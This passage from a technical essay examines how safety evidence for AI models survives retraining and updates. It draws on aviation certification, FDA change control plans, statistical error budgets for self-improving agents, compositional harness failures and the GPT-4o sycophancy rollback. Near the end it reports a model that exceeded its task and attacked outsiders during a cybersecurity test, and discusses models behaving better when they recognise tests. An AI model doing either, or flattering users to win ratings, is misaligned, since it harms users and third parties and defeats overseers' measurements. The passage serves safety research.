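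The size and position of the MAX's new engines affected how the aircraft handled. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* explains that Boeing added an automatic system, MCAS, to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on its tail. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then modified it to work at low speeds as well. This modification made a relatively harmless system much more aggressive, so the effort to make the new aircraft behave like its predecessor added a new hazard.

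On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta. Nine days later, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to tell pilots what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself, but the MAX stayed in service. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, and three days later the FAA grounded the MAX in the United States. The two crashes killed 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the noses down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall.

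The FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the flight control system. The panel included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. In October 2019, the panel concluded that the certification had followed the Changed Product Rule. The process worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or how pilots would respond. The rule did not require anyone to analyse all interactions across the whole aircraft.

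The panel also found that the FAA and Boeing had applied some newer safety methods only partly or not at all. It warned that an aircraft with complex, interacting systems can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe, because regulations cannot cover every situation.

Assessors can trace the effects of a change only if they know what the change is. According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA could not properly judge Boeing's certification work on MCAS because it had "inadequate awareness" of what the system did and limited involvement in the oversight. The panel also cited undue pressure on the Boeing staff doing that work. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports a finding that Boeing withheld key information from pilots and regulators. The panel suggested that poor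 communication may help explain why nobody dealt with the consequences as MCAS grew more powerful.

The first of the Joint Authorities Technical Review's twelve recommendations was to evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its pilots and maintenance crew. The amount of work should depend on the size of that effect. The review also called for criteria to determine when an old design can no longer support newer safety requirements and the manufacturer has to change it or apply for a new certificate. With a similar criterion for AI, a developer would know when to stop chaining guarantees and carry out a full assessment.

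The *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists three safety issues with MCAS: it relied on a single sensor, could issue repeated commands, and had too much authority over the stabiliser. In November 2020, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* replaced the emergency order of 2018. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, the MAX needed four design changes before it could return to service, including new routes for the stabiliser's wiring. Operators also had to test the sensors and test-fly each aircraft.

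A special committee of the Department of Transportation recommended that future changes under the Changed Product Rule include a systematic human factors analysis of every safety-critical function involved, according to the FAA's response to the committee. PolicyRisk's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops* reports a later requirement that goes beyond the original repairs. Starting one year after the FAA approves the 737-10, new MAX aircraft will need an enhanced system for measuring the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a way to switch off false stall and speed warnings, or equivalent features.

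### Why retraining leaves little unchanged

Aircraft and ordinary programs at least have separate parts. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) notes that most edits to a program affect only a small part of it, whereas most updates to a neural network change weights in one or many of its layers. The network uses these weights for many different inputs, so an update made to improve one behaviour can alter others. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, even retraining the same image classifier from a different random starting point changed about a tenth of its answers. Retraining could therefore affect almost every claim about a model's behaviour.

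Some of the work may still be usable. Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, a tool that reuses mathematical proofs about small networks. A typical proof shows that a classifier gives the same answer for every slightly altered version of an image. The verifier first tries to prove this for all the altered images at once. If that fails, it splits the problem into cases, possibly hundreds, and tries again. IVAN saves the splits that worked for the old network, removes those that did not help, and starts from the rest when verifying the new network.

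In tests on networks stored at lower precision, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One proof took less than 2 seconds instead of 76. Larger updates reduced the savings. When Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 2%, IVAN was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as verifying from scratch. With changes of 10%, it was slower for four of the five networks.

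IVAN reuses the plan of the old proof but checks every case on the new network, so the result is a full proof about the new version and does not assume that the update was harmless. Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old division into cases is sufficient when an update makes a small enough change to the last layer alone. For larger changes, *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) warns that many of the old results no longer carry over.

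Reusing proofs is difficult even when the network stays the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses results from a verifier's work on one question to help answer closely related questions about the same network. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies another form of sharing, in which a general intermediate result covers many questions. If the questions affect the network in very different ways, a result broad enough to cover them all is usually too imprecise to prove anything. In some of these cases, sharing is very unlikely to save any time. The paper's tool, which skips sharing when it would not help, was only 1.13 times as fast on average as an existing method.

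The networks in the IVAN experiments had between 300 and about 9,500 neurons, far fewer than a language model. The properties being verified were also easy to write as formulas, but no such formula exists for a harmless answer. Developers of language models have to rely mainly on tests, and each test measures only the version it was run on.

Some evidence still counts after retraining. An audit of the training data and a test of the login system still apply to the data and the system they examined. An expert analysis of how criminals might misuse a model can remain valid if the model's abilities have not changed much. But the developer needs new evidence for any claim about how the new model works with the rest of the system. For example, a filter that caught the old model's harmful answers may miss harmful answers that the new model words differently.

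### Planning for updates in advance

Buhl and colleagues list when and how to update a safety case after deployment as a topic for further research. One proposal is a "living" safety case that the development software updates automatically. Xiaofei Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), describes a system in which each safety claim is a small machine-readable record of the property, how the developer measured it, the result, and the test conditions. The record also contains a hash of the model or dataset, so the developer can check whether the claim refers to the current version. If the records do not satisfy the developer's safety policy, the software blocks the release.

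The system also has rules for how claims change during development. For example, a dataset might carry the claim that it contains no personal information. After training, this becomes the claim that the model resists attempts to extract memorised data, which the developer has to measure on the new model. Such rules correctly prevent a claim about one thing from being applied unchanged to another.

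Other rules may be less reliable. For two models that vote on the answer, Zhao suggests using the lower of their robustness scores as a conservative estimate for the combination. If one model withstands attacks on 80% of inputs and the other on 60%, the combination would score 60%. But the inputs on which both models withstand attacks may be only 40% of the total, and if a single wrong model can decide the outcome, the combination could be right on only that 40%. Automation would then quickly spread an incorrect claim through the safety case.

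US regulation of medical software takes a more practical approach through the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future updates in its original application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the product. The manufacturer can then make the covered updates without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan is available for both premarket approval and 510(k) clearance. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which follows its first final guidance of December 2024.

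As Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, reports, a plan should contain:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

For a brain-scan program like ContaCT, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners. The manufacturer could promise to keep sensitivity and specificity within fixed margins on a specified test set. The plan would not cover using the program to look for tumours.

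A plan can specify a test of the whole updated program, so the manufacturer does not need to find a part of the model that retraining leaves unchanged. It also fixes the tests and margins before anyone sees the results. But a mistake in an approved plan affects every update made under it. If the test set contains too few scans from children, for instance, each new version can pass while getting worse for them.

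This approach works best for products with a narrow purpose, where the manufacturer can say what will change and what counts as an error. The developer of a general-purpose model could write a similar plan for routine fine-tuning or a new filter. Writing one for a newly trained model would be much harder, because the developer may discover the model's abilities only after training.

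## Limiting errors that add up over many updates

Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can release one update after another without a new review. The product can still get worse over time, even if every update passes its test. The tests may permit small losses, which add up. A test may also mistakenly pass an update that is worse than allowed, and the chance that this has happened at least once grows with every test. Updates that are harmless on their own may also cause harm together.

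### Losses that the rule permits

Feng and colleagues simulated the first of these problems after the FDA proposed letting companies update medical software under a protocol fixed in advance. Their acceptability rule allowed an update if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 0.05 and at least one improved. In one simulation, each update lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, alternating between the two. A manufacturer could produce such a series in good faith, for instance by making the program simpler or cheaper.

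If the reference version is always the predecessor, the rule permits every one of these updates. For a program that starts at 0.80 on both measures, the series looks like this:

| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 |
| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 |
| 20 | 0.6750 | 0.6750 |

Each pair of updates worsens both measures by 0.0125, so 20 updates worsen them by 0.125. A program that missed 20% of cases at the start would then miss 32.5%.

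The decline was slower in the simulation because the tests had limited data and passed only about nine updates in 200 rounds. Sensitivity still fell from 0.788 to 0.715 on average.

Comparing each update with the first version stops this series at the second update. By then, both measures are 0.0125 below where they started, so the rule rejects the update because neither measure has improved. If the rule only applied the margins and didn't require improvement, it would first reject the seventh update.

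The first version is a poor reference once the product has improved. In another simulation, the proposed updates got better for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The program was soon so far ahead of the first version that comparing updates with that version let most of the declines through. In the running example, suppose updates have cut the rate of harmful answers from 0.4% to 0.1%. If an update may be up to 0.1 percentage points worse than the first version, the developer could accept one that raises the rate to 0.5%. The model would still be within the 1% limit, but its users would get five times as many harmful answers as before.

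Feng and colleagues therefore also tried a policy that requires each update to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far. These are the results for sensitivity (specificity was nearly the same):

| Reference version | Steady decline, final value | Ups and downs, final value | Large improvements, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no updates) | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Predecessor | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
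| First version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.779 |
| All approved versions | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.753 |

Only the policy of comparing each proposal with all approved versions did well in both of the first two simulations. In the third, where every proposal was four percentage points better than the current version, it approved good updates more slowly, partly because it had a stricter limit on errors that the other two policies did not have. Another practical drawback is that the developer must keep every approved version working and run each one on new data.

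Adding comparisons does not make this policy more likely to accept a bad update. The policy compares an update with the oldest version first and stops at the first failure. A bad update is accepted only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, so the chance of a false acceptance across the whole series is no higher than the error rate of one comparison.

All three policies assume that the patients stay much the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated updates that were worse on average but looked better at certain times. In that simulation, the policy that used all approved versions had an average sensitivity of 0.687, compared with 0.712 for a program that was never updated.

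### False acceptance and error budgets

A test at the 5% level will pass up to one in twenty of the updates that it should reject. If a developer tests 20 such updates independently, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

After 100 tests it is over 99%.

These figures are a worst case because they assume that every update is just bad enough to break the rule. In the running example, the test with 31,000 items has a 5% chance of passing an update that raises the rate of harmful answers by 0.1 percentage points. It would pass an update that raises the rate by 0.2 points only about once in 50,000 tests. A single false acceptance therefore usually does little damage if the test is large. The worst case becomes more realistic when an automated system proposes hundreds of changes, most of them useless.

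A developer can limit the total chance of false acceptance by dividing it among the tests. If exactly 20 tests are planned, running each at a 0.25% level keeps the chance of any false acceptance to at most 5%. If the number of tests is unknown, test k can use a level of 0.05/[k(k+1)], which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.012% for the twentieth. These levels never add up to more than 5%, because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1) and most of the terms cancel in the sum.

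Wu and colleagues use this schedule in their statistical version of the Gödel machine. Their main theorem has two conditions. Given everything that has happened before, test k must accept an update that brings no improvement with a probability of at most αₖ. The levels α₁, α₂ and so on must add up to at most δ. Then:

P(the system ever accepts an update that brings no improvement) ≤ δ

The proof adds up the tests' error probabilities. It does not require the tests to be independent, so developers may use the results of earlier tests to design later updates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system's average score never falls from one version to the next. Margins do not accumulate, because every accepted update must be an actual improvement. A developer could use the same error budget for non-inferiority tests instead, but the margins of those tests would add up.

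The error budget has to cover every test, including those that an update fails. Wu and colleagues require the developer to record each test before seeing its results and never to restart the count. Otherwise a team could keep reusing the first test's generous 2.5% error allowance.

Later tests also need more data, because they have to meet a stricter standard. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a number of items that is enough to detect a true gain of μ with probability 1 − β:

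n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

For a gain of 0.01 and a power of 80%, this gives:

| Test | Level αₖ | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 203,000 |
| 20 | 0.012% | 365,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 454,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 577,000 |

The formula is conservative because it allows for the largest possible variation in scores. If two versions differ on only 5% of pass/fail items, a paired test needs roughly 4,000 items at test 1 and 10,000 at test 20. The number of items needed rises slowly with either method. The thousandth test needs nearly three times as many as the first by the formula, and nearly five times as many with the paired test.

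### What the budget bought in experiments

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small problem, choosing settings for a program that calculates integrals. Each of 2,000 simulated runs went through 40 proposed changes. When the system adopted changes after a quick check on eight items, 76.5% of the runs included at least one change that did not help. With the error budget, none did, but the system needed about nine times as many evaluations. However, testing every change at the ordinary 5% level also produced no errors, and it took slightly fewer evaluations than the budget.

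In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, so it prevented very little harm. It also blocked useful changes. When the larger improvements available were worth 0.10, the system accepted 0.3 improvements per run with the budget and 1.3 without it.

They also used the method to train an image classifier. The first update raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the confirmation test, so the system adopted it. The second looked 0.4 points better during development but did no better than its predecessor on 25,000 random draws, so the system kept the old version. Two tests are too few to show how often the method makes mistakes.

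Like the guarantees from reinforcement learning, the theorem covers only the score the developer chose. It also assumes that updates cannot alter the tests, the test data or the record of the budget.

A strict lifetime budget may eventually stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test can use only a fixed amount of fresh pass/fail data, the system will accept only a finite number of updates. The proof gives no useful estimate of when updates will stop.

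Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting errors within a moving window. In their simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in any window of about 15 rounds is at most 0.2, and tests stop counting toward the limit once they leave the window. Over 200 rounds, this limit would permit two or three bad approvals. A second version of the policy permits more errors after each proven improvement. Feng and colleagues concede that neither version can limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. To achieve both, they suggest that experts could carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling updates in between. In a chained argument, each expert analysis would serve as a new base case.

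### Certificates for agents that change themselves

Several papers from 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents that edit their own harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and code around a language model. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on Wu and colleagues' method. Every change to the agent needs a certificate that records the decision and how much of the error budget it used.

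An "anytime-valid" test lets the developer check the results after every item and stop whenever they are convincing. With an ordinary test, repeated checking raises the error rate, because the developer can wait for a lucky streak. An anytime-valid test works like a series of bets. The developer starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on each item, winning if the new version does better and losing if it does worse. If the new version is no better, the chance that the money ever grows by a factor of 1/α is at most α. At the twentieth test in the schedule above, the developer would need to turn one unit into 8,400 before accepting the update.

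The theorems behind Sengupta's certificates assume that the tasks, the evaluator and the range of possible changes are independent of the system being tested. A self-improving agent may produce all three, and Sengupta calls it an open conjecture that the guarantees still hold in that case. He also left the test for harness edits out of his live coding experiments because it took too long, so those experiments provide no evidence about how well the test works.

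Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a minimum gain for each update. A new version must improve by a set amount on tasks that the current version fails, and its results on the other tasks may change only slightly. After subtracting the possible loss on those other tasks and the uncertainty of the estimates, the developer gets a guaranteed gain Δ, which has to be positive. If the error rates of all the tests add up to at most 5%, then with 95% probability:

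total improvement ≥ sum of the guaranteed gains of all adopted updates

Here, the permitted losses do not add up as they do in the margin inequality. The developer has to collect fresh reference data after adopting each update. If users start asking for different things, the developer must also subtract an allowance for that shift.

The rule stops working for systems that are already very good. A chatbot that answers 0.4% of requests harmfully can improve by at most 0.4 percentage points. If the permitted change on other requests and the measurement error add up to more than that, no update can pass, even one that removes every harmful answer. Cai and colleagues propose using the new version's measured losses in place of the full permitted change. This alternative can approve further improvements, but the evaluation takes more resources as the possible gains shrink.

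### Using the same test set again

Collecting thousands of new test items for every update is expensive, so developers tend to reuse a benchmark. Reuse creates a problem that an ordinary error budget does not solve. Suppose a developer makes random changes that have no effect on average and keeps those that raise the benchmark score. The score will climb even though the model gets no better on anything else, because each change the developer keeps happens to suit the benchmark's items.

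*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a system may adopt a change that does not help. If the system picks the best of several candidates, it tends to pick one that scored well by luck. If it runs many tests, some unhelpful changes will pass by chance. And if earlier results on the same test items influenced a candidate's design, the candidate is no longer independent of its test. Using fresh data in every round would remove only the third problem, and a standard correction for multiple tests addresses only the first two.

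The REUSE method keeps one hidden test set and restricts what the designer of the updates can learn from it. After each round, the designer finds out which candidate won, if any, but sees no scores or results for individual items. The test set can therefore influence later candidates only through this short list of decisions.

The lists can be counted. Suppose there are K candidates in each round and the system has adopted p changes before round t. The number of possible lists is C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds with an adoption. With two candidates per round and one adoption before round 3, for instance, there are four possible lists. For any given list, the designer's next candidates would be the same whatever the test items were, so an ordinary paired test is valid. REUSE divides the error budget among all the lists that could have occurred. With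 a total budget of α, each comparison gets:

α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

With probability at least 1 − α, every change that the system adopts is then a true improvement.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a data set about forests, in which a program has to identify one type of tree cover. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment 30 times and used 50,000 separate examples to check whether each adopted change really helped. With a test set of 2,000 examples, the results were:

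| Method | Changes adopted in 30 runs | Adopted without real improvement | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that keeps an elite of high scorers | about 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.7 points |
| Best of up to eight, if it beats the current version | about 390 | 75 (19%) | 7.0 points |
| Each test at the 5% level | about 192 | 4 (2%) | 6.5 points |
| Budget divided equally among all tests | about 39 | 0 | 2.4 points |
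| REUSE | about 96 | 0 | 7.0 points |

The result supports REUSE, but less strongly than a fall in the error rate from 20.7% to zero suggests. By the rule of three, no errors in 96 adoptions is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. The equal division also made no errors, although it ignores the influence of earlier results, so the experiment does not show that counting the lists was necessary. The method that adopted 75 useless or harmful changes reached the same final accuracy as REUSE, because its good changes outweighed them. Those bad changes matter less to a developer who only wants a better product than to one whose safety argument depends on every step.

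It is also unclear why REUSE did so much better than the equal division, since with eight candidates its formula sets a stricter level at every round after the first adoption. Sun and colleagues mention that a designer can use development data to choose one candidate before the test, which removes the need to correct for eight. This may explain part of the difference. With 10,000 test examples, the gap almost closed, at 7.2 points for REUSE and 6.9 for the equal division.

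REUSE becomes less sensitive as the search goes on. Suppose the test set has 10,000 items and two versions differ on 10% of them. With eight candidates per round, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about 1.2 percentage points in the first round. By round 200, after five adoptions, it is about 3.2 points. Sun and colleagues also describe how to measure the total gain by comparing the current version directly with the first. This is often more precise than adding up the gains from each step, because it allows for uncertainty only once.

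The guarantee requires that the test set played no part in development and that developers learn only the decisions from it. A public benchmark that appears in a model's training data fails the first condition. Safety teams often break the second because they read the model's harmful answers to fix them. A team could use one set of requests to study failures and keep another for decisions, but it would learn very little from the second set about what went wrong.

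Wu and colleagues reused data in a different way when they trained their image classifier. For each test, they drew a new random sample from the same pool of about 50,000 images. This keeps the test valid even if earlier results influenced the new version, but the test only measures accuracy on that pool. If the classifier has adapted to the pool, that will show up as an improvement.

### Safe updates that are unsafe together

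An error budget treats each update as a separate decision. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how updates to different parts of an agent interact. In its introductory example, one update adds Bob to the group of people who may use the stored bank accounts, and another adds a new account to the agent's memory. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to an account that nobody meant him to use.

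They looked for such cases by running an agent on the same request in four configurations: without updates, with each update alone, and with both. They counted a pair only if the first three runs were safe and each update alone left the agent able to do its task. If the agent then broke a safety rule with both updates, they checked its actions to confirm that the combination caused the violation. They did the same with three updates, where all seven smaller configurations had to be safe. The updates came from existing methods for improving agents, and none was designed as an attack.

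| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

In total, there were 43 unsafe pairs and 18 unsafe triples. The rates depend heavily on how the researchers matched updates with tasks, so they don't estimate how often this happens in real products. But these cases show that approving updates separately can fail even without an attacker or statistical error.

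In a strict chain, the developer tests the second update on top of the first, so the dangerous combination is present during the test. To detect it, though, the test must include a request that triggers both changes. For example, an entry in an agent's memory may have no effect for months, until a later update leads the agent to use it. The problem is more serious when two teams test their updates separately against the same old version and then merge them, because neither test includes the combination.

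Testing every combination of versions soon becomes impractical. An agent with ten versions each of its memory, its prompts and its tools has 1,300 possible combinations of two or three parts. One more version of the memory adds 120.

Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that works while the agent is running. It keeps a map of parts that have acted together or that a small language model rates as likely to. When all the parts of a mapped combination become active, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect. This reduced the unsafe pairs from 22 to 2 on AgentDojo, from 2 to 0 on Agent-SafetyBench and from 19 to 1 on Agent Security Bench. The monitor checked 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds to each task. Checking every action left one unsafe pair in total, but added 80 to 140 seconds. An existing method that retests the whole harness after each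 update left 12, because it misses combinations that stay inactive during the tests.

The monitor cannot catch a combination that is missing from its map. It also relies on a checker to recognise dangerous actions, and the one pair that survived the check of every action shows that the checker can be wrong.

### Five good edits and a bad one

*HarnessX* (2026), a report by the Darwin Agent Team, describes a system in which a language model repeatedly edits an agent's harness. Before accepting an edit, the system checks that the agent can still do every task it could do before. This rule seems stricter than one that allows a margin, since it permits no regressions.

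In each of five consecutive rounds, the system added a reminder to the instructions of an agent that handled customer service for a telecom company. The agent's rate of compliance with the rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as newer reminders began to conflict with older ones. A reviewing model identified all five edits as the same kind but approved a sixth because the predicted effects of the earlier edits had mostly occurred and the system had recorded no regressions. Compliance then fell to 80.7%. The system recovered within two rounds by replacing the reminders with a different design.

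The rule missed the growing conflict because it recorded only whether the agent succeeded in at least one of two attempts. Suppose the agent's chance of success on a task falls from 95% to 70%. It will still succeed at least once in two attempts 91% of the time, so the rule will usually record no change. In practice, a rule against all regressions still allows some loss. Its hidden margin is the largest loss its test is likely to miss.

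These hidden losses can add up to a large drop in accuracy. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, the system spent 15 rounds editing a single harness shared by all 103 tasks. Accuracy peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round and ended at 49.5%, although every edit had to pass the rule. The report attributes the decline to small regressions that could not be detected individually.

*HarnessX* addresses this by keeping several variants of the harness and sending each task to the variant that has done best on similar tasks. An edit to one variant then cannot harm tasks that go to another. With this method, accuracy on GAIA reached 87.4% and did not decline. The method assumes that tasks fall into fairly separate groups, and edits to the same variant can still conflict. A developer who used it for a safety argument would need a step claim for every variant and evidence that requests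 go to the right one. *HarnessX* also scored the system on the same tasks that had guided its edits, so the variants may do worse on new ones.

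## Keeping measurements comparable from version to version

A step claim compares two scores, so both must measure the same thing. A safety score depends on the test questions, the model's settings, the judge that marks the answers, the users the questions represent, and the standard for an acceptable result. Any of these can change even when the name of the measure stays the same.

### Tests that leak, wear out or get replaced

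Test items leak when they end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model answers 5% of one kind of request harmfully. If 400 of a test's 1,000 items have leaked and the model has learned a safe answer to each, its measured rate is 3%, even though users still get harmful answers to 5% of these requests. Unlike overfitting to a reused benchmark, this can happen even if the developer has never used the test to choose between updates.

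Tests also become too easy. If two versions pass every item, the comparison cannot show which is safer. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), an AI judge graded answers from 1 to 7. One model got the top grade for 97% of its answers, so the scale had almost no room to show that another model was better.

Replacing a worn-out test solves that problem but breaks the series of scores. In this invented example, the developer replaces the test twice and runs only the newest version each time:

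| Version | Harmful answers on test A | On test B | On test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | not run | not run |
| 2 | not run | 6% | not run |
| 3 | not run | not run | 3% |

The tests may differ in difficulty, so the recorded scores don't establish whether version 3 is better or worse than version 1, even though the rate seems to have risen and then fallen below its starting point. Version 3 is worse on test C if version 1 would have scored 2% on it, and better if version 1 would have scored 5%.

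Running the predecessor on each new test makes the individual steps comparable. Suppose version 1 scores 7% on test B, version 2 scores 4% on test C, and each one's successor does one percentage point better on the same test. Version 3 may still have lost everything that version 2 gained on test B, and the developer wouldn't know because nobody ran version 3 on that test. To compare the first version with the last, the developer has to give both the same test.

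### Judges, settings and users

Changing the judge between versions can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose the old model answers 4% of requests harmfully and the judge recognises half of those answers, so the model scores 2%. The new model answers 3% harmfully, but the developer has switched to a judge that recognises 90% of harmful answers, so the new model scores 2.7% and looks worse even though it is safer. If the developer had instead switched from the better judge to the weaker one, a model whose true rate rose from 4% to 5% would have appeared to improve from 3.6% to 2.5%.

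Kaplan recommends using the same judge before and after an update, because the judge's errors then cancel unless the model changes only in ways the judge cannot see. This seems slightly too optimistic, because a judge that misses harmful answers also understates any increase in them. Kaplan's own classifier recognised only 77% of answers known to contain harmful medical advice. With such a judge, a true rise of 0.13 percentage points would look like 0.1 points, so a developer who wants to limit the true rise to 0.1 points would have to set the margin at about 0.077.

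Keeping the same judge also means keeping the same version of it. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. If a developer used such a model as a judge, scores could change even though the tested model had not.

The model's settings can matter more than the judge. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One set of questions tested whether the model would turn down resources and powers its task did not require. With reasoning on, the model gave aligned answers 1.2 percentage points less often when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful than when all of it was correct. With reasoning off, the difference was 30.4 points. Allowing even 256 tokens of reasoning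 hid about four-fifths of that difference.

An update could therefore pass a comparison with reasoning on and fail badly for customers who switch reasoning off to save money. Kaplan recommends testing both ways. The experiment used deliberately damaged small models, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in commercial models.

Finally, users' requests change over time. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 0.2% of homework questions and 2% of requests for personal advice. If personal advice grows from 5% to 20% of requests, the overall rate rises from 0.29% to 0.56% without any change to the model. A test set with the old mix of requests would still give 0.29%.

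### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, days after releasing it because the update had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For such updates, it often tests many small changes to the training process separately, combines them in one model, and evaluates the result. The candidate changes in April were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

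Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

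The reviewers had this evidence before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not told its expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

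The A/B test was a weak check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that learns to please users will get good ratings, so the same ratings had become less informative about whether its answers were good for users.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

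OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems with deception, hallucination or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle and had not announced it proactively. It said there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and that it would now announce even minor updates and list their known limitations.

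One of its main lessons was that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in a conversation about a marriage or an illness than in one about a spreadsheet, so the old tests would have understated the risk even if they had measured sycophancy.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. If newer models do this more often, their scores improve without any change in how they treat real users. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Then:

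measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose an old model recognises 10% of tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 20% of the others. Its measured misbehaviour rate is 18%. A new model scores 4%. It may still misbehave in 20% of the tests it does not recognise, but recognise 80% of tests instead of 10%. Or it may recognise 20% of tests and misbehave in only 5% of the others. Both would produce a score of 4%, but the new model is safer in use only in the second case.

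Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem in 2026. During a cybersecurity test in July, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models in 100 similar simulated situations. Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs, while three newer Claude models did so in at most 1%.

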